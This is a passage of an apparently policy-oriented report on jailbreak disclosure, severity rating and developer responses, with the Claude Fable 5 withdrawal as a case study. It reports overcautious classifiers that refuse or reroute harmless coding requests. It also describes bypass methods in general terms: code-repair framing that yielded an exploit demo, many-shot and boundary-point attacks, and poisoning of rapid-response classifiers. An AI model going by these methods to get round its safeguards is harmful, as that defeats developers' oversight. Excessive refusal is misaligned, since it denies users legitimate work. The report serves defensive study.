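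Two years later, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) was more specific. It reports that the researchers gave at least six weeks' notice before publication to the two companies whose systems they had attacked. Both companies reproduced the attack with UK AISI's help and were working on countermeasures when the paper appeared. The researchers released no code or working prompts, and left out enough detail that copying the attack would take substantial further research. Their statement doesn't mention notifying companies whose systems they hadn't tested.

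The two companies were still working on the problem after six weeks, more than three times the 13 days that the developer in the landlord example needed. A repair schedule based on ordinary jailbreaks may therefore be far too short for a new class of attack.

Other researchers do not notify developers. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports successful jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author contacted none of the companies, because the methods used familiar kinds of framing, such as presenting a request as academic work, and revealed no new technical flaw. The paper leaves out the exact prompts. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A developer may know about a kind of jailbreak without knowing that it still works on its latest model, and a short email would have given it that information.

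Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, examined a form of misuse that often needs no jailbreak. The study tested 110 surveillance requests on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. The chatbot gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests, including one for a network of hidden microphones in an apartment. The paper doesn't mention notifying OpenAI. The results show that the problem extends well beyond any single kind of request. They don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain developed the requests by trial and error and one person judged the answers.

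| Finding | Notice before publication | Progress by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking, April 2024 | Some, length not published | Anthropic had some countermeasures |
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, September 2025 | About six to ten weeks | Fixed within one business day |
| UK AISI's boundary point attack, February 2026 | At least six weeks | Two companies working on it |
| *ADVERSA*, March 2026 | None | Not reported |
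| Hussain's surveillance study, 2026 | None mentioned | Not reported |

Hussain finished testing in mid-May 2026 and the paper cites a page dated July, so the results took at least six weeks to reach the public. Threat actors were already misusing models this way more than a year before the study began. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts for using ChatGPT to debug a tool that monitored social media for protests. Academic studies like this are better at showing how far a known problem extends than at giving the first warning of it.

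Even a researcher who wants to give notice may not know when to expect a reply. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the disclosure policies that mention AI include some commitment on response times, compared with 31% of those that don't. Some promise an answer within 90 days, and others only "as soon as possible". Of the 12 reporting systems that *FLARE-AI* surveyed, only two ask whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to. They are run by Google and CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. Without that information, a developer can't tell how much time it has left before the flaw becomes public.

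### Legal protection and account bans

Testing safeguards usually means breaking a company's terms of service. A researcher who asks a model for dangerous information a hundred times looks much like a threat actor, and the company may close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against good-faith research. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting an independent body such as a university vouch for the researchers.

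Developers offered much less than this at the time. OpenAI, Google and Meta gave some legal protection to people who looked for conventional security flaws, according to a companion article, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. This protection did not cover research on wider safety problems, with partial exceptions at OpenAI and Cohere. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes a promise of protection hard to rely on.

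Legal promises have since become more common. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, and in 18% of the others. But a clause protects only research that the policy allows, and policies rarely allow jailbreaks. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. It covers safety as well as security problems, and builds partly on the Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop.

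Researchers in the United States who study AI safety rather than security could still face claims under copyright and anti-hacking law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office acknowledged this problem but did not create an exemption for AI research.

Researchers also still risk losing their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes companies suspending people who report flaws. A promise not to sue doesn't stop an automated system from banning someone. OpenAI had to disable its enforcement so that UK AISI could work efficiently, and an ordinary university team has no such exemption. Hussain used ChatGPT without logging in, mainly to see what any member of the public would get. This also meant there was no account to ban, but it would have made it harder for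 OpenAI to tell the study from real misuse.

Registering research accounts in advance would help both developers and researchers. Otherwise, a university team testing whether a model will pose as a landlord would look like the fraud ring, and investigators could waste days on it. But criminals would also want registered accounts, as the forum offer of accounts for vetted security teams suggests. The developer would therefore need to keep monitoring these accounts and ask about activity that doesn't fit the research plan.

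### One report for several developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but the person who finds it usually has to notify each company separately. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and 33 co-authors (2025) proposed that developers accept reports about a broad range of flaws, protect the people who send them, and build a shared system for distributing them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented these measures as a new standard for the industry.

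*FLARE-AI* puts that idea into practice. On its form, the person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Other reports need only six answers, though researchers can fill in up to 30 fields. They then choose which developers, security agencies and public databases should receive the report, and the system sends it without keeping a copy.

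The form also asks which version of a model someone used, and whether they reached it through a website, another company's product or their own software. Developers need these details because safeguards can differ between versions and between routes of access. Most of the 12 existing systems ask only for the model's name.

If a researcher discovers that five companies' models will all carry out the landlord fraud, one form can warn all five companies at the same time. Without the form, four of them may not find out until the researcher's paper is published. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors.

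OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the system, and several of the organisations involved have agreed to connect to it. Its designers have tried it with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it brings in more reports or speeds up fixes. Wider distribution also gives more people a chance to leak a jailbreak before it is fixed. A researcher who finds a serious universal jailbreak may be wiser to notify the few developers whose models they have tested and let those developers warn others through the Frontier Model Forum.

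### Whether publication helps attackers more

A company that received private notice of a paper's findings learns little from the published version, so the reason to publish has to be that it helps everyone else. UK AISI's researchers argue that defenders of many kinds of AI system need to know about the class of attack they studied. They notified two companies, but many AI companies have no channel for receiving a report, and a public paper may be the only warning that reaches them.

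Publication can also put pressure on companies that ignore private reports. Piao and colleagues report that researchers told several providers about a way to fool commercial language systems with hidden changes to text. The researchers received little response, and most providers had not fixed the problem by the time of their paper. Independent papers also help outsiders judge how secure models are. Davies considers this hard because companies' reports, academic work and social media posts give such different impressions.

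The case against publishing is stronger for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws, because developers have often only partly fixed the problem when the waiting period ends, and they can't fix copies of a model that criminals have already downloaded. Many of the companies that publication is supposed to warn also lack the staff to respond.

How much attackers gain from a paper also depends on how simple its method is. Anthropic said it published many-shot jailbreaking partly because the method was so simple that others would probably discover it soon. But simple methods are also the easiest for amateurs to copy. UK AISI's attack is more complex, and few criminals could rebuild it from the published description, though a well-funded intelligence agency might benefit just from knowing that such an attack works.

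Hussain's study contains some evidence for both sides. In the pilot tests, ChatGPT frequently refused well-known jailbreak phrases from the JailbreakHub research, which suggests that publicity had helped defenders, or at least had not kept those phrases useful. Yet the jailbreak requests in the main study drew on strategies from published research, and 40 of the 55 worked. When ChatGPT refused a plainly worded request, Hussain tried again with a standard opening adapted from an earlier academic study, and ChatGPT then helped in 8 of 22 cases. Hussain did not repeat the requests without the opening, so some of the eight might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

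Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have broadly welcomed public programmes for finding and fixing AI safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Their support for reporting flaws doesn't necessarily extend to publishing the prompts. The evidence favours UK AISI's compromise, which was to notify the affected companies, wait, and then describe the attack in general terms without the details needed to copy it. However, a small developer can't test its own model against an attack it has never seen. *ADVERSA* partly solves this by offering its full materials to researchers who ask, and authors could do the same for developers after checking who is asking.

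Developers could also measure the effect of publication directly by counting how many accounts tried a method in each of the eight weeks before a paper came out and the eight weeks after. If dozens were already trying it before publication, defenders mostly learned from the paper what attackers already knew. If the first attempts came the day after publication, attackers probably learned something from the paper, and the authors should reveal less next time.

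## Judging a report and responding to it

Staff have to triage every report, whatever its source, which means deciding whether it is real, new and serious, and how fast to act on it. Most reports don't justify an emergency response, and a developer that treats them all alike will be slow to handle the few that do.

### From a warning to a decision

Staff start by reproducing the behaviour with the same model version and safeguards. They also need to check which model gave the answer. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and in a screenshot the older model's answer can look like a successful jailbreak of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which of the two models they were using.

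Next, staff compare the method with a catalogue of known ones. An old method that works again can be more urgent than a new one, because many people may already know it.

Staff then check what the jailbreak gives a threat actor that other tools don't. They try the same task with weaker models and freely available software. If those give the same answer, blocking the jailbreak on one service protects few people. But this comparison covers only the report's examples, and the jailbreak might produce something worse on a harder task, so staff should also try harder tasks.

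The answers and a search of past logs both help staff rate the report's severity. If 30 unrelated accounts have already used a jailbreak, knowledge of it isn't limited to the developer and the person who reported it. Staff can also learn from the search when the misuse began and which accounts to investigate.

For fraud, searching the logs first makes sense. In the invented landlord case, reproducing the behaviour proves almost nothing, because the model will write a polite letter about a flat for anyone. Comparing the model with other tools doesn't help either, since the fraudsters could write the letters themselves. How serious the case is depends on how many accounts are sending these letters and how many tenants have paid a deposit.

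Once staff have built a safeguard, they test it on the reported jailbreak, on reworded versions and on a large sample of harmless requests. They then watch for variants, because people who relied on the old jailbreak will try to repair it. The person who reported the jailbreak is a good choice to test the new safeguard because they have already beaten the previous one.

These steps can overlap. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. In the landlord example, a temporary limit on the matching accounts could have started on day 24, nine days before the new classifier.

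### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is developing the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use its strongest hacking model for defence. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff score a jailbreak on four axes:

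| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill an attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
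| Discoverability | How easily a threat actor can get the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the first CJS level. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Without this rule, a famous and easy jailbreak that produced nothing useful would still get points on the other axes.

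Staff may raise the first level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it, for example, because the flaw has no quick fix or because it and other unfixed flaws make each other worse. The ban on lowering the level makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing finding after scoring it, although the developer can still give low scores in the first place.

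Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4. A demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

A third example concerns Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month and assumes that no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large. Staff could also have raised the rating as far as critical, even for a narrow jailbreak, because the listed reasons for raising a rating include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would have no capability gain and would rate CJS-0.

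Ratings therefore need dates, because capability gain falls as other tools catch up and discoverability rises when somebody posts the method. A developer that rates a private report as low in June should rate it again if the method appears on Telegram in July.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS draft with CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for the government. According to Resilient Cyber, one weakness of those scores is that they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The CJS draft has the same gap, though developers can partly fill it by searching their logs. The draft also leaves out what the jailbroken model can access. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service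 chatbot.

Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies maintaining a scale for their own products, and suggests that an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, should take over. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's competing project, but so is Anthropic. The objection is reasonable because a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores.

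The hacking classifiers that accompany the scale do not cover fraud. The scale itself would not work well for fraud, because it puts capability gain first and a scammer can usually write the same messages by hand. The harm comes from the number of messages. The GTG-15001 dating apps would score close to zero on capability gain, even though at least 25,000 people had talked to their personas. A severity scale for fraud would need to count victims and losses, and measure how much labour the model saves.

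### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic proposed the scale after a dispute about a single jailbreak took its two newest models offline for more than two weeks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

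Before the release, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this zone the safety margin. A jailbreak could therefore get past the classifiers but reach only material that Anthropic considered low-risk.

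Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Within days, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have broken Fable 5, which Anthropic denied. The two sides may have meant different things by "jailbreak". Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* explains that developers tend to reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass, while many researchers use it for any method that produces restricted output.

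Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were also testing Fable 5. They gave it open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, according to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws first. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

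Amazon told Anthropic promptly, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

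Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

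The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. If Anthropic had received Amazon's report by 11 June, the public waited at least 20 days for a working countermeasure. Anthropic had probably finished the classifier sooner, since the government had to agree to the model's return.

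### The argument over the Amazon report

Anthropic's main argument was that the method gave attackers nothing new. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. By the logic of the later scale, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 because it added no capability.

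Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She considered the requests ordinary defensive work, because people who protect software have to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She thought the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic chose her, but she said it wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Their support is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself because, as Moussouris noted, her colleagues had not read the report.

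The government saw a bypass in a model whose underlying abilities it considered uniquely dangerous. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The government's argument is partly sound, because Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find but not what the same method could do with difficult code. Anthropic says the method did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published tests on harder examples.

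The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic, which described the behaviour in the report as routine defensive work. Anthropic's own list of restricted activities puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the demonstration was a failure of the safeguard even if it was trivial.

On balance, the evidence supports Anthropic's view that this jailbreak was minor. The episode is a poor guide to how governments respond to jailbreaks, because relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Fortune (2026) also mentions reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access.

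Anthropic, Axios and Fortune all say that Amazon's report brought Fable 5 to the government's attention. Hall, of the independent bounty 0DIN, credits Pliny's public claim instead, and is probably wrong. His test results are more useful. On the day of release, 11 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The safeguards had clearly improved, though the shutdown cut the test short and the count doesn't measure how harmful the 11 were.

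### Which warning came first

The earliest known warning came from a trusted tester, UK AISI. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal by the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites the model card for Fable 5, the document that describes the model's abilities and safeguards. According to the card, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably considered UK AISI's method too narrow to count.

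| Warning | Date | Where it went first |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's jailbreak | Apparently before release | Anthropic |
| 0DIN's 11 known jailbreaks | 9 June | Not stated; 0DIN published the count on 16 June |
| A jailbreak file, untested | 10 June | Readers of a dark-web forum |
| Pliny's claim | Between 9 and 12 June | Everyone on X |
| Amazon's report | By 11 June | Anthropic, then the White House and the Treasury |
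| Calls from at least five other companies | 11 and 12 June | Government officials |

Amazon's report had the largest effect because the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it to people who could act at once, though it was not the first warning or obviously the most serious. Anthropic had the report before the government did, but the government issued its order about a day after Jassy's call. Most developers could not train and test a new classifier in that time.

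The table includes no confirmed case of a threat actor using any of these methods to cause harm. Anthropic didn't say in its two public accounts whether it searched its logs for earlier use of the Amazon method. The results of such a search would have been hard to interpret, because programmers routinely ask models to repair code. The logs should have been complete, since the model was three days old and Anthropic was keeping conversations for 30 days.

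### Telling the government

Anthropic has made voluntary promises to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, to show them its threat reports before publication, and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. It has not said which jailbreaks and misuse patterns count as significant or how soon it will report them. A rule based on a severity scale could settle both, for example by requiring developers to report anything rated CJS-3 or higher within a day.

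Officials also need a way to judge the reports they receive. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent office for jailbreak reports. The office would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. It would also coordinate who hears about it and decide when to publish. Had the office existed in June 2026, its staff could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before the Commerce Department issued its order.

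CNAS would rate a jailbreak on different axes: how many requests it works on, how dangerous the answers are, how many people can obtain the method, and whether it survives a long conversation or an extended task by an agent (its depth). The CJS draft has no separate axis for depth, although a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less useful for a complicated attack.

A central office would have drawbacks. It would hold working jailbreaks for many models, making it an attractive target for spies. Companies might also hesitate to report weaknesses to the National Security Agency, which conducts espionage as well as defence. And the office would do little about fraud. If a developer found the landlord ring, telling the police and the property websites would be more useful than telling a national security agency.

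### Building a defence from a few examples

Developers can often build a countermeasure from very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested the approach that Anthropic later adopted. They gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it summarise the strategy, then write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 such attempts for each type of jailbreak and trained a classifier on the results and on ordinary harmless prompts. They then adjusted the classifier's threshold so that the system refused about as many requests as before.

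The researchers tried this with six types of jailbreak on three models. After one example of each type, new jailbreaks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often. Modified versions, such as ones that used a different code to disguise the request, succeeded 93.6% less often. Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. Without them, an average of 12% of all the test jailbreaks still worked, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less.

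A success rate of 1.3% can be too high. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance, someone who tried 100 times would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. So the developer also has to notice repeated attempts and act against the account.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response works best when each harmful answer does little damage, because the developer can make repairs before the harm accumulates. If one answer could cause a disaster, a repair made afterwards comes too late. They also assumed in their tests that the developer could recognise a harmful answer once the model had given it. That is plausible for weapons instructions but not for compliments written for a romance scam.

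A newer approach is to train the model itself to resist jailbreaks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a jailbroken version. The model normally refused the plain requests, and training taught it to refuse the jailbroken versions in the same way. This method needs little data, but the test jailbreaks had the same format as the training ones, so the results don't show how well it works on unfamiliar types. Training also affects the model's other behavior, so developers would probably use this method for the model's next version and rely on a classifier in an emergency.

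Rapid response can also create a new weakness. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that outsiders can corrupt the classifier's training by planting doctored reports. Staff should therefore inspect the generated examples and test each new classifier with harmless requests on many subjects before using it.

### What repairs cost harmless users

Almost any countermeasure can look successful if nobody counts the harmless requests it blocks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) measured both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests. On a Qwen model, the layered defence lowered the success rate of persistent attacks by 29.3 percentage points, but raised the share of harmless test prompts refused from 9.6% to 19.6%. On a Llama model, that share rose from 8.0% to 25.6%. The harmless test prompts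 resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

Extra protection also came with more false refusals for each point of reduction in attack success. On Qwen, a simple reminder to behave responsibly lowered attack success by 11.7 points for each additional point of false refusals, while the layered defence lowered it by only 2.9. A developer should therefore try a simple repair first and check whether it is enough.

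Fable 5 was already unusually strict before the Amazon report. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged its filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, the request fell back to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on the programming benchmark ProgramBench. A fallback is less annoying than a refusal, but a customer who needs the stronger model still doesn't get it.

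As Moussouris had predicted, the new classifier flagged more of programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how many. Without that number, outsiders can't judge whether blocking a low-severity method justified the extra false alarms. In July, Moussouris published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

Mistaken blocks add up if a developer keeps adding classifiers. Suppose each of 20 classifiers wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of conversations, the share that the system built by Cunningham and colleagues flagged in its trial. Together they would block 1%, or 100,000 harmless conversations a day on a service that handles 10 million. A developer can avoid much of this by combining old classifiers into a single retrained one and dropping those that no longer protect anyone. For example, a classifier that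 stops a model from finding Log4Shell had some value in December 2021 but has almost none now.

Developers can also make exceptions for users they have checked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes plans to widen access for researchers through better classifiers and trusted access programmes. Anthropic still considers the model dangerous in biology without safeguards, because it could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. A jailbreak in biology could therefore be serious enough to justify blocking many harmless requests, even though the Amazon jailbreak looked minor by the same test.

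## What each source costs in privacy

Detecting misuse means storing, scanning and sometimes reading what users write, which they are less likely to notice than the blocking of a harmless request. Searching usage data affects nearly everyone who uses a model, whereas a bounty report may contain only the sender's own conversations.

### How long developers keep conversations

Developers generally keep consumers' chats longest. Google deletes chats in the Gemini app after 18 months unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. If the user switches off activity saving, Google keeps chats for 72 hours. But if a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside contractors. This protects the user, but it presumably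 also prevents a contractor who recognised the invented landlord scam from looking up the account's other chats.

Users of the Claude app can delete a chat at any time, and Anthropic then removes it from storage within 30 days unless automated systems have flagged it as a violation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep the text of a flagged chat for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. A score reveals much less than a conversation, but if a novelist's story is wrongly flagged, its score could stay on file for years after the text is deleted.

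Rules for businesses vary with the product and the contract.

| Service | How long the developer keeps conversations | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | 18 months by default; up to 3 years after human review | Google's reviewers and contractors, for a subset of chats |
| Claude app | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | A small number of authorised staff, for safety work |
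| OpenAI's models through its API | Up to 30 days by default | OpenAI staff, unless the customer has an exemption |
| Gemini through its API | 55 days | Authorised Google employees, after a flag |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Up to 90 days, flagged prompts only | Authorised Google employees |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, business use | At least 30 days by default | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag |

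The API figures come from OpenAI and from Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud customers that have signed a master agreement are exempt from the 90-day logging by default, so Google's ability to examine a suspicious prompt may depend on the customer's contract. When a business uses Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Astra through Google Cloud, both Google and the model's developer may run automated checks on the conversation logs, according to Google Cloud.

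Consent is weak in all these arrangements. A consumer accepts the terms when signing up. In a business, one authorised person accepts them for everyone, including customers whose messages an employee pastes into a prompt. The people who chatted with the personas on the GTG-15001 dating apps hadn't accepted any AI company's terms, because they didn't know they were writing to an AI. Some told a persona about a serious illness, and Anthropic found those messages while sampling the conversations for evidence of fraud. Investigators could hardly have asked the victims' permission first, but they can limit how many such chats they read and how long they keep copies.

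Targeted searches also expose harmless users. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In most of the biological cases it published, it withheld the names of the institutions, countries and disease agents because the people involved were working scientists and it did not claim that they meant harm.

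### The 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic introduced the rule on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule ended zero data retention for both models but didn't affect consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept.

Anthropic gave the example of a jailbreaker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A system that scores each request and keeps no record can block nearly all of them without detecting that they came from the same person. Counting blocked requests per account would reveal this without storing any text. The count would not reveal Anthropic's other example, an espionage campaign, if each request looked ordinary enough to pass. I think the argument for keeping text is sound in such cases, but it doesn't justify keeping it for 30 days rather than 10 or 60.

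To protect the stored text, Anthropic records every instance of human access in a log that reviewers can't alter, and it lets eligible customers supply their own encryption keys and see records of who viewed the text. Still, within days of the release, it acknowledged that the retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies such as Microsoft restricted their staff's use of the models.

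Many customers accepted the security argument, according to Anthropic, and the objections were mostly about customers' own obligations rather than whether Anthropic would misuse the data. A company that lets another firm hold its data has to notify its own customers and revise contracts. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety. A reviewer at Anthropic who opened a flagged conversation could put a law firm in breach of its duties even if the flag was false. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows storage that has a legal basis and a limited purpose, so Willing's claim that storing such data violates the GDPR is too sweeping.

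In September 2026, Anthropic partly relented on the 30-day rule. The rule remains the default and also covers Fable 5.2, released in November, but eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention for their own internal applications. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw this option, including in response to misuse. Limiting it mainly to internal use makes sense, since a company that gives outsiders access may not know how they use it.

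### A research platform that hid behind zero retention

The chikungunya case shows what can go wrong when outsiders get such access. The research platform sent its traffic through American infrastructure and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. A classifier could still block the grant application, since it needs no stored text, but Anthropic couldn't have learned from the classifier alone that the request came from a platform, or who else was using that platform.

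Investigators seem to have learned much of this because the platform's developers carelessly did their own programming through resellers and fake accounts, outside the zero-retention channel. In that work, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to blocked requests and had Claude write much of the code that sent blocked requests to other companies' models. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

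This is good evidence that zero retention can hide persistent misuse, but weaker evidence for the Fable 5 rule. Anthropic discovered the platform in May 2026, before the rule existed, and none of Anthropic's biological cases involved Fable or Mythos. The rule does not cover older models, so it would not have applied to this traffic. Checking who receives zero retention, and whom they serve, might have helped more. Anthropic concluded that it needs evidence about accounts and institutions as well as stored data.

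### Automated monitoring that staff can't read

Anthropic and OpenAI both now propose analysing stored conversations without letting their own staff see them. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can leave the data in the customer's cloud account, the customer's staff review the flags. This should work well when someone has stolen a bank's access key, because the bank wants to know. It is less suitable when the customer is misusing the model, as the research platform was. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, but it doesn't explain in its announcement what its investigators would see in such a case.

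OpenAI previewed its counterpart, Private Safety Processing, two weeks before Anthropic's change. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a signal that gives the company only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can act against an account on that basis, and the customer may share the underlying text when appealing. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

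This kind of signal protects privacy well but is poor at revealing new misuse, because someone must have defined the category beforehand. If the landlord ring worked through such a customer, the system might report "fraud, medium severity" or, more likely, nothing. No analyst could read the messages and recognise a method that had not yet been named. Neither announcement says whether the software can compare data across customers, which it would have to do to find a ring operating through several companies.

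OpenAI also makes exceptions to zero retention. If its classifiers detect a possible image of child sexual abuse, it retains the image for human review, because American law requires companies to report such material. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read what the classifiers flag. However, OpenAI promises the customer advance written notice, which gives a threat actor time to leave.

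Google uses another technique for its "Google Frontier Models", a category that currently contains one model with looser hacking safeguards. Its software turns the logs into what Google Cloud calls "anonymized shingles". In computing, a shingle is a short run of consecutive words. For example, "the flat is still available" contains three three-word shingles: "the flat is", "flat is still" and "is still available". Two messages that share most of their shingles are nearly identical. If a system stores each shingle only as a scrambled code, it can detect that forty accounts are sending the same letter without keeping the letter in readable form. Google doesn't describe its own method in that much detail. Any such method would work poorly against a ring that had a model reword every message.

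### Hiding individuals in a crowd

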